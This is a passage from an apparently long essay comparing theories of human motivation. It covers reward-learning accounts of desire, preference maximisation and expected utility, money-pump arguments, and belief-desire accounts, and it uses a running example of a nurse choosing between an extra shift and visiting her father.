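Most of this research concerns how animals learn, but a theory of motivation also has to say what it is to want something. Timothy Schroeder connected the two in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed the idea with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their reward theory of desire, to want something for its own sake is for the brain's learning system to treat it as a reward. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) repeats their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles, and his brain releases a positive learning signal. So Juan wants something that the smile signifies, such as his partner's approval.

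On this theory, desires normally produce both action and pleasure, but neither is essential to desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across, gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. Most people would not say that he *wants* the radios on, even though he reliably acts as if he did. The reward theory implies that they are right, as long as a playing radio produces no learning signal in him. The mice that Greenstreet and colleagues trained by stimulation were perhaps a little like Radioman.

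The theory also explains how the nurse can be asleep and still want her father to be well. Her desire is a lasting feature of how her brain is organised, and thinking of him can activate it. The theory does not imply that she is selfish, because her brain could treat his good health as a reward.

Leonard Katz, who reviewed Schroeder's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2005, objected that it conflates two meanings of "reward". A reward in the everyday sense affects what people do next because they expect another. In the psychological sense, a reward is anything that strengthens the behaviour before it, even if the learner expects and notices nothing. Even if rewards in the everyday sense are things we want, it doesn't follow that a theory of rewards in the psychological sense tells us what wanting is.

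Arpaly and Schroeder could give up the argument from ordinary speech and say they are looking for whatever in the brain causes the behaviour and feelings we associate with desire, much as chemists looked for what water is made of. But then their theory would depend heavily on the details of the brain, and Katz had doubts about those too. Dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and Katz cites a finding that 14% of them fire at unpleasant events such as pain. The results of Costa and colleagues add to the difficulty, because if predicting a neutral cue wrongly can release dopamine, the theory needs some way to pick out the learning signals that make a thing wanted.

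Katz's other main objection concerns hunger. Schroeder says that because our desires for food come and go with the body's needs, we want food only as a means to keeping blood sugar and the like at the right level, which we want for its own sake. Katz finds this implausible for a hungry child reaching for a bread roll. Schroeder does seem to confuse the function of the child's appetite with what the child wants.

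Pober accepts the general approach but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the learning system. They identify desires with how the system responds to a reward when it arrives, whereas Pober identifies desires with the system's predictions of what will be rewarding. For example, Marge has never tasted frog legs and feels sick at the thought of them, but she tries some out of politeness and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along. On Pober's theory, she started to want them when she learned what they were like.

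The choice between these versions matters for addiction. Pober interprets the evidence as showing that addicts' brains persistently overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, this is a mistaken prediction, so an addict may not want the drug as much as her behaviour suggests. Pober identifies the prediction with the desire itself, which means the addict does want the drug very much. Pober's version is closer to how we usually talk about wanting and fits better with Berridge's finding that people can come to want a drug more without enjoying it more.

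A review of the 2014 book, also in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, questions whether all desires belong to the reward system. Animals without dopamine do not act, but that may only show that desires need dopamine to have any effect. Some desires might begin as judgements about what would be best and produce action through the dopamine system. The nurse's desire to keep her promise could be one of these. The possibility that desires come from more than one source is harder to dismiss than the reviewer's other suspicion, that the theory is a kind of egoism in which every action is for the agent's own reward. That suspicion seems wrong, since the nurse's brain can treat her father's comfort as a reward without her seeking anything for herself.

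### Sripada's valuationist model

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, gives reward learning a still larger role. He set out his valuationist model in a 2025 paper, *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture*. In de Font-Reaulx's summary, simple mental representations of how much value to expect from things steer behaviour. These representations are not beliefs or judgements, and a creature can have them without concepts.

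In a later talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada applies reinforcement learning to almost everything people do, including how they make choices about money and about right and wrong, where they direct their attention, and what they keep in mind. On this view, deliberation and self-control don't compete with the reinforcement learning system, because people learn when each is worth the effort. When the nurse stops to think about her promise, she does so because she has learned to value stopping to think.

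An obvious objection is that people care about things that evolution could not have programmed them to find rewarding. Sripada's example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. But a child may enjoy displays of athletic skill and watching games with his father and friends. Through these experiences his reward system becomes attached to the team, after which a Lions win is rewarding in itself. The nurse could have become attached to her father's company in a similar way.

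Attachment makes the model much more believable, but also harder to test. Juechems and Summerfield observe in *Where does value come from?* that the world does not award people points as a video game does, so a person's rewards have to come from inside. If a theorist can explain any devotion by saying that the person's reward system must have become attached to its object, the model risks being empty, as hedonism did. It needs to predict which attachments people will form. Sripada calls his own account of this process a decent first pass, and says that whether people are reinforcement learners is an open empirical question.

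### Does a reward learner want reward?

Even if Sripada is right, the fan wants the Lions to win, and he may never have thought about his reward signals. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should expect this. Turner writes mainly about artificial agents but begins with a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These were probably thoughts such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". The brain strengthens a thought about reward only if the person was having one. So although reward shapes what people want, they don't normally come to want reward itself.

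Turner's test for a reward optimiser is whether it would reliably choose reward without the pizza over the pizza without reward. Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods eventually find the behaviour that brings the most reward, provided the learner explores its options thoroughly. Turner says that if people met this condition, learning would force us to become drug addicts even if the cocaine were on the other side of the world, because it is very rewarding. But people can foresee what addiction would do to them and refuse to try the drug, for the sake of things they already care about.

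This argument has a gap when applied to people. Turner later limited it to learners that adjust their behaviour directly, without a model of the world, but people often plan. A planner who predicts each option's reward and picks the highest seems to be aiming at reward.

Steve Byrnes had already suggested how a planner could avoid this, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. Byrnes imagines a planner with desires and a simple-minded demon that edits them. Whenever the planner gets more or less reward than her desires predicted, the demon adjusts her desire for whatever she was thinking about. Together, the planner and the demon roughly maximise reward, but the planner herself only wants things such as sweets, friendship or not stubbing her toe again.

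Prediction errors help to explain why a child who likes sweets doesn't come to want reward instead. She learns early on that sweets are rewarding, and years later that they cause a certain signal in her brain. The thought of the signal predicts the same reward, but the thought of sweets already predicts it correctly. The prediction error is therefore zero, so her desires don't change and she goes on wanting sweets. Byrnes does expect some credit to go to reward itself occasionally, which would leave most people with a weak desire for it among many other desires.

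Turner guesses that most people who were not very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Yet most people refuse Nozick's experience machine. Turner and Byrnes both note that pleasure and reward may not be the same thing, but people treat pleasure as one of the things worth having, and few would give up everything else for it.

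De Font-Reaulx replies in *Two Notions of a Goal* that Turner is right about what people pursue but wrong to treat reward only as a force that shapes them. On De Font-Reaulx's view, reward is a success metric rather than a target state. People need this metric because they never stop learning, whereas an artificial agent that has finished training can keep pursuing the aims it has. De Font-Reaulx also cites evidence that the brain compares options on a single scale.

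De Font-Reaulx's more recent theory treats reward signals only as evidence of value, which allows a person to correct them. Someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less, without having taken a bite. The signal that a drug produces artificially is like an optical illusion, which we can learn to ignore. This theory explains more of what people do than a simple theory of reward-seeking can, but it requires a value separate from the signal, since otherwise the signal could not be misleading. He defines that value only by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation.

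The difference shows if the nurse becomes depressed and her evenings with her father leave her feeling nothing. If she wanted only reward, she would have no reason to keep visiting once she had learned to expect none. On Turner's account, she may still visit because she learned to want her father's company and his good, although months of disappointment could wear that desire away. On de Font-Reaulx's account, she can also recognise that the illness is distorting the signal and still believe that the visits are worthwhile.

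## The view that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences

On this view, people rank their options and choose the one they rank highest. An economist can say that the nurse prefers the visit to the shift without deciding whether pleasure, learned reward or duty explains her preference. A preference is satisfied when what the person prefers happens, whether or not she feels satisfied. If the nurse would like the neighbours to look in on her father while she is abroad, they satisfy her preference by doing so, even if she never hears about it.

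### From pleasure to ranking

As long as utility meant pleasure, economists who wanted to measure it had to measure feelings. They later realised that the order of a person's preferences was enough for many purposes. Suppose a person can compare any two options in a finite set, and her preferences are transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Then there is a utility function that represents her ranking.

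Some economists went further and tried to do without states of mind. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) names Vilfredo Pareto, Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman as pioneers of this approach. Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, first published in 1938, derives preferences from observed choices. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. She is inconsistent if she later buys the second when she could have afforded the first.

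A preference order is not enough when a choice involves risk. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, compare two gambles, one with equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other with equal chances of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if only the order matters, we can replace the 5 with a 10, because the order stays the same. The second average is then 5, and the second gamble looks better. To compare gambles, we need numbers that also represent how far apart the outcomes are.

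### Measuring preference by risk

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such numbers, developing an idea that Frank Ramsey had proposed in 1926. They measured how strongly a person prefers something by the risks she would take to get it. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it relies on four axioms:

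1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
3. Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
4. Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a chance of B at least as much as the same chance of A, provided that she gets the same thing in both cases if she loses.

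Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility. To find the expected utility of a lottery, we multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Her preferences determine the utility function except for its zero and unit, which we can choose freely, as we can when we measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

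We can build such a scale for the nurse. Let the visit have a utility of 1 and an evening alone a utility of 0. We then ask her to compare the shift with a lottery that gives her some chance of the visit and otherwise an evening alone. Suppose she is indifferent when the chance of the visit is 70%. Then

*u*(shift) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This number lets us predict other choices. Suppose there may be a bus strike, and if she turns down the shift and no bus comes, she will spend the evening alone. If she thinks the chance of getting to her father's is 80%, she should turn down the shift, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. If she thinks the chance is only 60%, she should take the shift.

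The 0.7 does not mean that she would enjoy the shift 70% as much as the visit. We also can't use it to compare her with a colleague whose scale is identical, because, as Steele and Stefánsson point out about a similar case, one person may think of her best option as a dream come true while the other thinks of it as the best of a bad lot.

If the nurse would not accept even the smallest risk of breaking her promise for any amount of money, her preferences would violate continuity, and no scale of this kind could represent them. People often say they have preferences like this. Steele and Stefánsson note that many people would refuse to risk their lives for $10, but would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The nurse probably also takes a small risk of missing her bus when she stays ten minutes longer to finish her notes. Independence is more doubtful as a description of people,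 who often violate it when one of their options is certain.

In most decisions, nobody tells us the probabilities. For such cases, the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, those preferences determine both her utilities and a single set of probabilities that represents her beliefs. For example, if the nurse would rather bet £20 on the bus being on time than on it being late, she presumably thinks it is more likely to be on time.

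But Savage's proof requires preferences over some strange options. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody could choose this act, so no choice could reveal how a person ranks it.

### Room for any motive

This view is attractive mainly because it covers every motive without needing a theory of the mind. The axioms require a person's preferences to be consistent, but they put no limit on what she prefers. Hausman observes that people who consistently sought pain for themselves could satisfy the axioms of ordinal utility as well as anyone. The nurse's utility function would be the same whether she ranked the visit first because she enjoys it, because it is good for her father or because she promised.

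The preference view also avoids the main difficulty with hedonism. A hedonist has to show that the soldier who dies for her comrades expected some pleasure from it, whereas an economist can say that she preferred their survival to her own. Utility is not a further thing she was trying to get. The view also doesn't depend on settling what dopamine does, which neuroscientists still dispute.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preference maximisation as a full account of human motives. It still calls the approach "wildly successful", because modern economics rests on it and it has influenced sociology, law and cognitive science.

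### Money pumps

Sensible people can have preferences that are not transitive. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can tell three lumps from one, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one.

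The money-pump argument aims to show that such preferences are irrational. Suppose she has a cup with one lump. She is happy to swap it for a cup with three lumps, and then to swap that for a cup with two. She then pays a penny to swap the two-lump cup for a one-lump cup. She now has what she started with, minus a penny, and the seller can repeat the trades.

The usual reply is that she could see this coming and stop trading. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick, who pointed out that such a person need not act as if she wore blinders. Gustafsson accepts that this defeats the simple version of the argument and offers a better one. The seller announces three offers in advance and will stop as soon as she accepts one:

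1. She can pay a penny to keep her one-lump cup.
2. She can swap it for a two-lump cup.
3. She can swap it for a three-lump cup.

If she reaches the third offer, she will accept it, because she prefers three lumps to one. At the second offer, she is therefore in effect choosing between two lumps and three, and she will take two. So at the first offer, her choice is between two lumps and one lump minus a penny. If she prefers one lump to two by more than a penny's worth, her foresight leads her to pay to keep a cup that was already hers.

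She might still escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson objects that she would have to refuse the three-lump cup at the end even though she prefers it, which he considers irrational. If she changed her preferences to fit her plan, she would no longer have the circular preferences at issue. But people seem to keep resolutions they would rather break, and Amartya Sen argues that moral commitment can work similarly.

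Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people *should* have transitive preferences. Somebody could have circular preferences about sugar all her life and never meet a seller who exploits them. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that people's actual preferences are transitive.

### Does the theory explain anything?

We can construct a utility function to fit any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. We might infer that she likes apples more than oranges. But we could also assign a utility of 1 to buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges, and 0 to everything else. That function fits her behaviour but doesn't explain why she bought the fruit or predict what she will buy next week.

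This objection succeeds against the claim that some utility function fits a person's past choices, but it is much weaker if the same function must also predict her next one. We gave the nurse's shift a utility of 0.7 on the basis of one comparison. If she then sets out for her father's when she thinks she has only a 60% chance of getting there, our prediction was wrong.

We could save the theory by saying that her preferences have changed, or that a visit during a bus strike is a different outcome. Economists who want to make predictions have to limit such explanations. Hausman says they assume that preferences stay mostly the same over the period studied and do not depend on which other options are available. Researchers can test these assumptions, which often turn out to be false.

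However, a preference can predict a choice without explaining much, as when we say only that the nurse went to her father's because she preferred to go. Hausman answers that economists also connect preferences among actions to beliefs and to preferences among outcomes. The nurse prefers catching the number 12 bus to the number 14 because she wants to see her father and believes that the 12 goes to his street. This explains her choice of bus and predicts that she will switch if the routes change, but it doesn't explain why she wants to see her father.

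### Preferences and mistakes

People sometimes fail to choose what they prefer. Suppose the nurse takes an extra shift every week and says each time that she regrets it. She may prefer the money, or she may prefer a free evening and be bad at saying no. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such questions can never be answered from behaviour alone. They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people want by observing them, but their result applies to any observer.

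They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knew what she would do in every situation, every reward function would be compatible with her behaviour, because some planner would turn it into exactly those actions. The table applies three of their pairs of planner and reward function to the nurse's visit.

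| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The visit is worth 1 and everything else 0 | She picks the option worth most | She visits |
| The visit is worth −1 and everything else 0 | She picks the option worth least | She visits |
| Everything is worth 0 | She visits, whatever her options are worth | She visits |

Nobody would believe the second or third description of her. When theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest, but this does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any correct description must contain enough information to reproduce everything the nurse does, and descriptions like those in the table add almost nothing to that minimum. A realistic description, which separates her wants from her biases, is likely to be more complicated. Its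 opposite, in which she wants the reverse of everything and systematically defeats herself, is about equally simple.

If we ask the nurse what she prefers, her answer is another piece of behaviour, and to rely on it we have to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. We make such assumptions about each other all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more systematic assumption, that people make reasonable use of limited time and thought. If so, choices that a person has thought about for longer are better evidence of what she prefers. If the nurse says yes whenever her manager corners her in the corridor, but no whenever she has a day to think, she probably prefers the free evening.

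We may still be able to know what people want, but the result means that we can't infer their preferences from their choices without some theory of how they choose. Revealed preference theory was supposed to make such a theory unnecessary.

### Choices or states of mind

Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) defends the opposite view. As Dietrich and List summarise it, economists should test their theories only against choices, and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. The three descriptions in the table would then differ only in wording, and there would be no further fact about whether the nurse wants to visit her father.

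Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices can be evidence of preferences without being all there is to them. Economists can also use other evidence, such as what people say or how their brains respond. Gul and Pesendorfer also think economists should ideally represent people as maximising some function. Dietrich and List call this a dogma, because people might choose in other ways. Herbert Simon, for example, proposed that people often settle for the first option that is good enough.

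Hausman takes a preference to be a total ranking in the person's mind. He uses an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala to show why choices alone are not enough to identify preferences. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences. A defender of revealed preference could say that Tony was choosing only among the restaurants he thought were open, but this defence depends on what Tony believes, which is also a state of mind.

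People also have preferences about things they cannot choose. The nurse prefers her father to stay healthy, and a voter prefers one candidate to win even though her vote will almost certainly not decide the election. We need these preferences to explain why the nurse nags her father about his tablets and why the voter votes as she does.

The mental account is therefore more useful for explaining motives, but it makes the axioms harder to satisfy. Completeness is almost guaranteed if preferences are just choices, because a person who has to choose will always choose something, but she may never have judged how the same options compare. Steele and Stefánsson doubt, for instance, that everyone could rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Hausman agrees that nobody has a complete ranking of everything, and treats completeness as an idealisation that works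 well enough when the options are few and familiar, such as in a choice between cars.

Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects Hausman's definition and argues that economists do not need to define preferences explicitly. They may not need a definition to predict what people buy, but doing without one is less satisfactory in a theory of motivation, which has to specify whether a preference moves people to act or only summarises how they act. We can accept that preferences are real states of mind without accepting mechanistic optimisation. Dietrich and List themselves deny that economists should replace mental states with brain processes, and the nurse could sincerely rank the visit above the shift without her brain calculating a utility for either.

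### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that even a mental ranking leaves out most of what matters to people. They call preference a *thin* concept because it means only that someone considers one option better than another. Values such as honesty, helpfulness and beauty are *thick* concepts, which also describe what is good about a thing. People construct their preferences from such values, so we need to know the values to predict how someone will rank options they have never faced.

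Suppose two nurses both rank visiting their fathers above taking a shift. One is going mainly because she promised to, and the other mainly for her father's company. Each father then rings to say that she needn't come if she is busy. The first nurse may well take the shift, while the second still wants to visit. Their original rankings did not show this difference.

An economist could reply that the utility function can include values. For example, we could give separate scores to keeping the promise and to the father's company, and add them. The shift is worth 0.7 to both nurses, as before.

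| | Keeping the promise | Her father's company | Visit she has promised | Visit after he releases her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second nurse | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

This function correctly predicts that only the first nurse will change her plans. So the objection does not show that utility functions must ignore values. But most of the explanation comes from the values, which we could not have found by looking only at how the nurses ranked the visit and the shift.

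Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this reply is not quite enough. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, a person has to work out what somebody else is trying to do and whether the action would help. A single score for helpfulness records only the result of this thinking. Adding scores together also assumes that people can always weigh their values against each other. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor think them equally good.

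They propose that people instead evaluate their options by each value separately, weigh the values against each other as far as they can, and then decide. This model still produces a ranking, so it keeps part of the economist's view, but the ranking comes from the person's values and may have gaps. If the nurse could not rank the visit against the shift, she would still do one or the other that evening, and her preferences would not explain which.

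## The view that people act on desires and goals

The belief-desire account of motivation holds that a person acts because she desires something and believes that her action will bring it about. For example, a nurse who wants to get to her father's street takes the number 12 bus because she believes it goes there. People explain each other's behaviour by desires and beliefs every day, and Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes the view as pretty standard in the philosophy of mind. The account can distinguish between two people who have the same preferences but want different things from the option they both rank first.

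### Hume and Davidson

The classic argument comes from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that people learn facts, including causes and effects, by reasoning, but that these facts move them to act only if they care about the things the facts concern. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. If he did not care about paying, knowing the total would not move him to act. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

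Hume also thought that reason cannot hold a desire back, because only an opposing impulse can. People think their reason restrains them because some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people hardly notice them. So if the nurse wants the money but calmly decides to visit her father, she does so because another desire outweighs her desire for the money.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the account its modern form in a 1963 paper, later included in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). According to Davidson, anyone who acts for a reason has a pro attitude, or favourable attitude, towards actions of some kind and believes that her own action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include urges, tastes and moral views as well as ordinary desires. The nurse might favour keeping promises and believe that catching this bus is a way to keep one.

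Such a reason picks out one feature of an action, whereas a total preference covers everything about an option. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. This is one action, but the person's reason explains it only as turning on the light. Similarly, the nurse gives up a night's double pay by visiting her father, but she does not go in order to give it up.

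Davidson also argued that reasons are causes, against the many philosophers of the time who, under Wittgenstein's influence, thought that a reason explains an action only by showing how it makes sense in its setting. A person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the nurse would also like to watch the football on her father's television. Either reason would make sense of her trip, but if she went only because she had promised, then presumably her wish to keep her promise caused her to go and her interest in the football did not. The account is therefore about the process that produces her action, although a desire could cause an action without anything in her computing a quantity.

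### The argument from direction of fit

Smith (1987) argued in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* that a belief cannot move someone to act without a desire. His argument uses a contrast between beliefs and desires called direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe had illustrated a similar contrast thirty years earlier with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he should change what is in the basket, but if the detective's list doesn't match, he should change the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's.

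Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who acts for a reason is trying to bring something about, so she has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. Desires are states that the world has to fit, whereas beliefs have to fit the world.
4. Therefore, anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

"Has to fit" is a metaphor, and Smith replaces it with a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. Suppose the nurse arrives and sees that her father is out. Any belief that he is in will tend to disappear, but a desire for him to be in will tend to last and to make her do something about it, such as ringing him. No single state could do both, because it would have to disappear and last in the same circumstances.

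But that holds only if the belief and the desire have the same content. The nurse's belief that she *ought* to be at her father's does not disappear when she notices that she is still on the ward, and it might well lead her to go to the bus stop. Smith's contrast does not rule this out. His supporters can point out that a depressed person may still believe she ought to visit yet feel no inclination to go. But this shows only that the belief sometimes fails to move people, not that it never moves anyone by itself.

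Smith's claim also risks being true only by definition. Like desires, hopes and wishes are states that the world has to fit, so he restates his claim in terms of Davidson's broader category of pro attitudes. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then of course there is a desire behind every action.

### Sinhababu's stronger version

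Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a theory that goes further than Smith's. It makes two claims:

1. Action requires a desire, and it requires no other mental state except a belief about how to get what one desires.
2. Reasoning can change what a person desires only if it starts from a desire she already has.

Smith rejects the second claim. He thinks a person can come to want something because she believes she would want it if she were fully rational. The nurse might decide that a fully rational person would want to keep promises, and so start wanting to keep hers. Sinhababu objects that reason would then be far more than the slave of the passions, since it could create new desires to oppose the old ones. On his theory, the nurse's conclusion would change nothing unless she already had a relevant desire, such as to be rational or a good daughter.

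Sinhababu gives desires effects besides action, so the first claim is not true by definition. A desire causes pleasure when its satisfaction becomes more likely or the person vividly imagines it, and displeasure when its satisfaction becomes less likely. It also usually draws the person's attention to things she associates with its object. So if a desire to keep her promise is moving the nurse, she should feel relieved when the late bus appears and uneasy when her manager asks her to stay on, and she should keep looking at the clock. People who act from duty often feel this way, and Sinhababu argues that desires explain their feelings better than the alternatives do.

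These feelings are good evidence that the nurse wants to keep her promise. They are weaker evidence for Sinhababu's second claim, because a belief about what she ought to do might have produced that desire. To find out, we would have to know what she wanted before she formed the belief, but we can nearly always suppose that she already had some very general desire, such as to do what is right.

### Seeing something good in what one wants

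Some theories treat a desire as only a disposition to act. Radioman is a problem for these theories. He turns on every radio he comes across but can give no reason for it. The theories imply that he wants to turn on radios, but this desire would not help even him understand why he does it. McCormack (2023) suggests in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* that his behaviour would make sense if he enjoyed the smooth turn of the dial, because he would then see something appealing in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related case from Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and his nerves then make him serve that way, although he has no desire to double-fault.

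Sinhababu can reply that Radioman has no desire to turn on radios, since success gives him no pleasure. Other philosophers draw the stronger conclusion from such cases that wanting something involves seeing some good in it. For Anscombe, an intentional action is one for which it makes sense to ask the agent her reasons, and those reasons come to an end when she mentions something desirable about what she is after. If a man says that he wants a saucer of mud but that there is nothing good about having one, we don't understand him. Davidson wrote that a man could have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without believing it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in. Davidson still thought that, in a rather thin sense, there is always something to be said for an action from the agent's point of view.

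Alex Gregory goes further and argues that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it, as long as the belief disposes one to act. His main argument is that desires respond to evidence. Someone wants a coffee, remembers that it would be her third before noon, realises that it would make her feel sick, and stops wanting it. A belief that she had reason to drink it would disappear in the same way.

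McCormack defends the rival view that a desire is more like a perception, in which the coffee looks good to the person who wants it. Gregory objects that appearances do not respond to reasoning. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after one has measured them. McCormack answers that how good something looks depends on how a person represents it, and that evidence can change the representation. Once the person pictures the coffee as something that will make her sick, it stops looking good. McCormack's account seems better because it also allows for someone who knows the coffee will make her sick and craves it anyway. On Gregory's view, she is like someone who holds on to a belief against the evidence, and we don't usually judge cravings that way.

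David Lewis found a mathematical problem for a related view, that a rational person wants something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. In the decision theory Lewis used, an option's value depends on what it would be like if it came about, so simply learning that it will come about does not change its value. If the strength of a nurse's desire to make a visit equals her confidence that the visit is good, then learning that she will make it must leave that confidence unchanged too.

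Ordinary evidence can make this rule fail. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 50% chance that she will visit and a 50% chance that a visit would be good, and treats the two as independent. She then learns only that at least one of these is true. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and the visit is good in two of them, so her confidence that it is good rises to 2/3. If she then learns that she will visit, two possibilities remain, and her confidence drops to 1/2. Defenders of the view have restated it to try to avoid this result, but the result does show that we cannot simply infer the strength of a desire from the strength of a belief.

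### Reaching a goal and stopping

Someone who wants to climb Mount Etna stops wanting to once she has climbed it. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, use this example to introduce the old idea that people cannot desire what they already have. Philosophers dispute whether this is true of every desire, but the example shows how having a goal differs from maximising. The climber can drop her goal once she reaches the summit, whereas someone maximising the total height she has climbed could always climb further.

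A goal also makes different outcomes equivalent. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon describe somebody planning a walk to the park. If she cares only about getting there, all routes are equally good. If she also wants a coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass her favourite café and those that don't, but the routes within each group are still equally good.

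We could turn any goal into a quantity by assigning 1 to the outcomes that meet it and 0 to the rest. But someone who maximised her chance of meeting the goal would behave oddly. After locking her front door, she might check it again and again, because each check makes it slightly more likely that the door is locked. Most people check once at most and then think about something else.

People also differ in how far they pursue a goal. In *The Life-Goals Framework*, Gloor (2022) describes a doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives at work but never plans her career, or gives money away, to save more of them. Gloor reserves the term "life goal" for aims that a person pursues with what he calls an optimising mindset, looking for better ways to achieve them in every part of her life. Even some life goals may not involve a score. Gloor suggests that a person might pass or fail at being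 a good parent, rather than earn as many points as possible. If the nurse wants to be a good daughter in this sense, a second visit in the same week would not make her twice as good.

### Satisficing

People may make many ordinary choices by taking the first option that meets their standard. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, called this satisficing in 1956.

Suppose the nurse is looking for a flat near her father's. She views one flat at a time and scores each from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. She decides to take the first flat that scores at least 70. If the first three score 40, 65 and 74, she takes the third and stops looking, even though a fourth might have scored 90.

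An economist might reply that she is maximising after all, once we count the cost of searching. Imagine that she has found a flat that scores exactly 70 and could still take it after seeing another. The next flat has a 30% chance of being better, and if it is, it will be better by 15 points on average. One more viewing is therefore worth

0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points.

If the time and trouble of a viewing are as bad for her as losing 4.5 points, a maximiser would set the standard at exactly 70. The same calculation gives the best standard for other amounts of time and trouble.

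| Cost of each viewing | Best standard | Average number of viewings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 60 | 2.5 |
| 4.5 points | 70 | 3.3 |
| 2 points | 80 | 5 |

So a single search cannot show whether she is satisficing or maximising, but her response to a change in costs might. If the letting agent offers video tours and the cost of a viewing drops from 4.5 points to 2, a maximiser should raise her standard to 80 straight away. Someone who just wants a decent flat may keep it at 70. However, Simon expected people's standards to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce. The nurse could therefore eventually end up close to 80 without estimating what a viewing costs or how much flats vary. Her choices would then look like a maximiser's, although she reached them differently.

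Simon's satisficer also needs to know less. To set the best standard, the nurse would have to work out how good the flats she hasn't seen are likely to be, which takes effort. She could try to take that effort into account, but working out how much effort to spend takes effort too, so at some point she has to stop calculating without having worked out that it was best to stop.

But satisficing is less plausible when a better option takes no extra money or time. If the agent shows her a flat that scores 74 and one that scores 90, at the same rent and on the same afternoon, she will almost certainly choose the second. So she still cares how good a flat is once it scores above 70, and her standard is probably a way of deciding when to stop looking.

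### Intentions and plans

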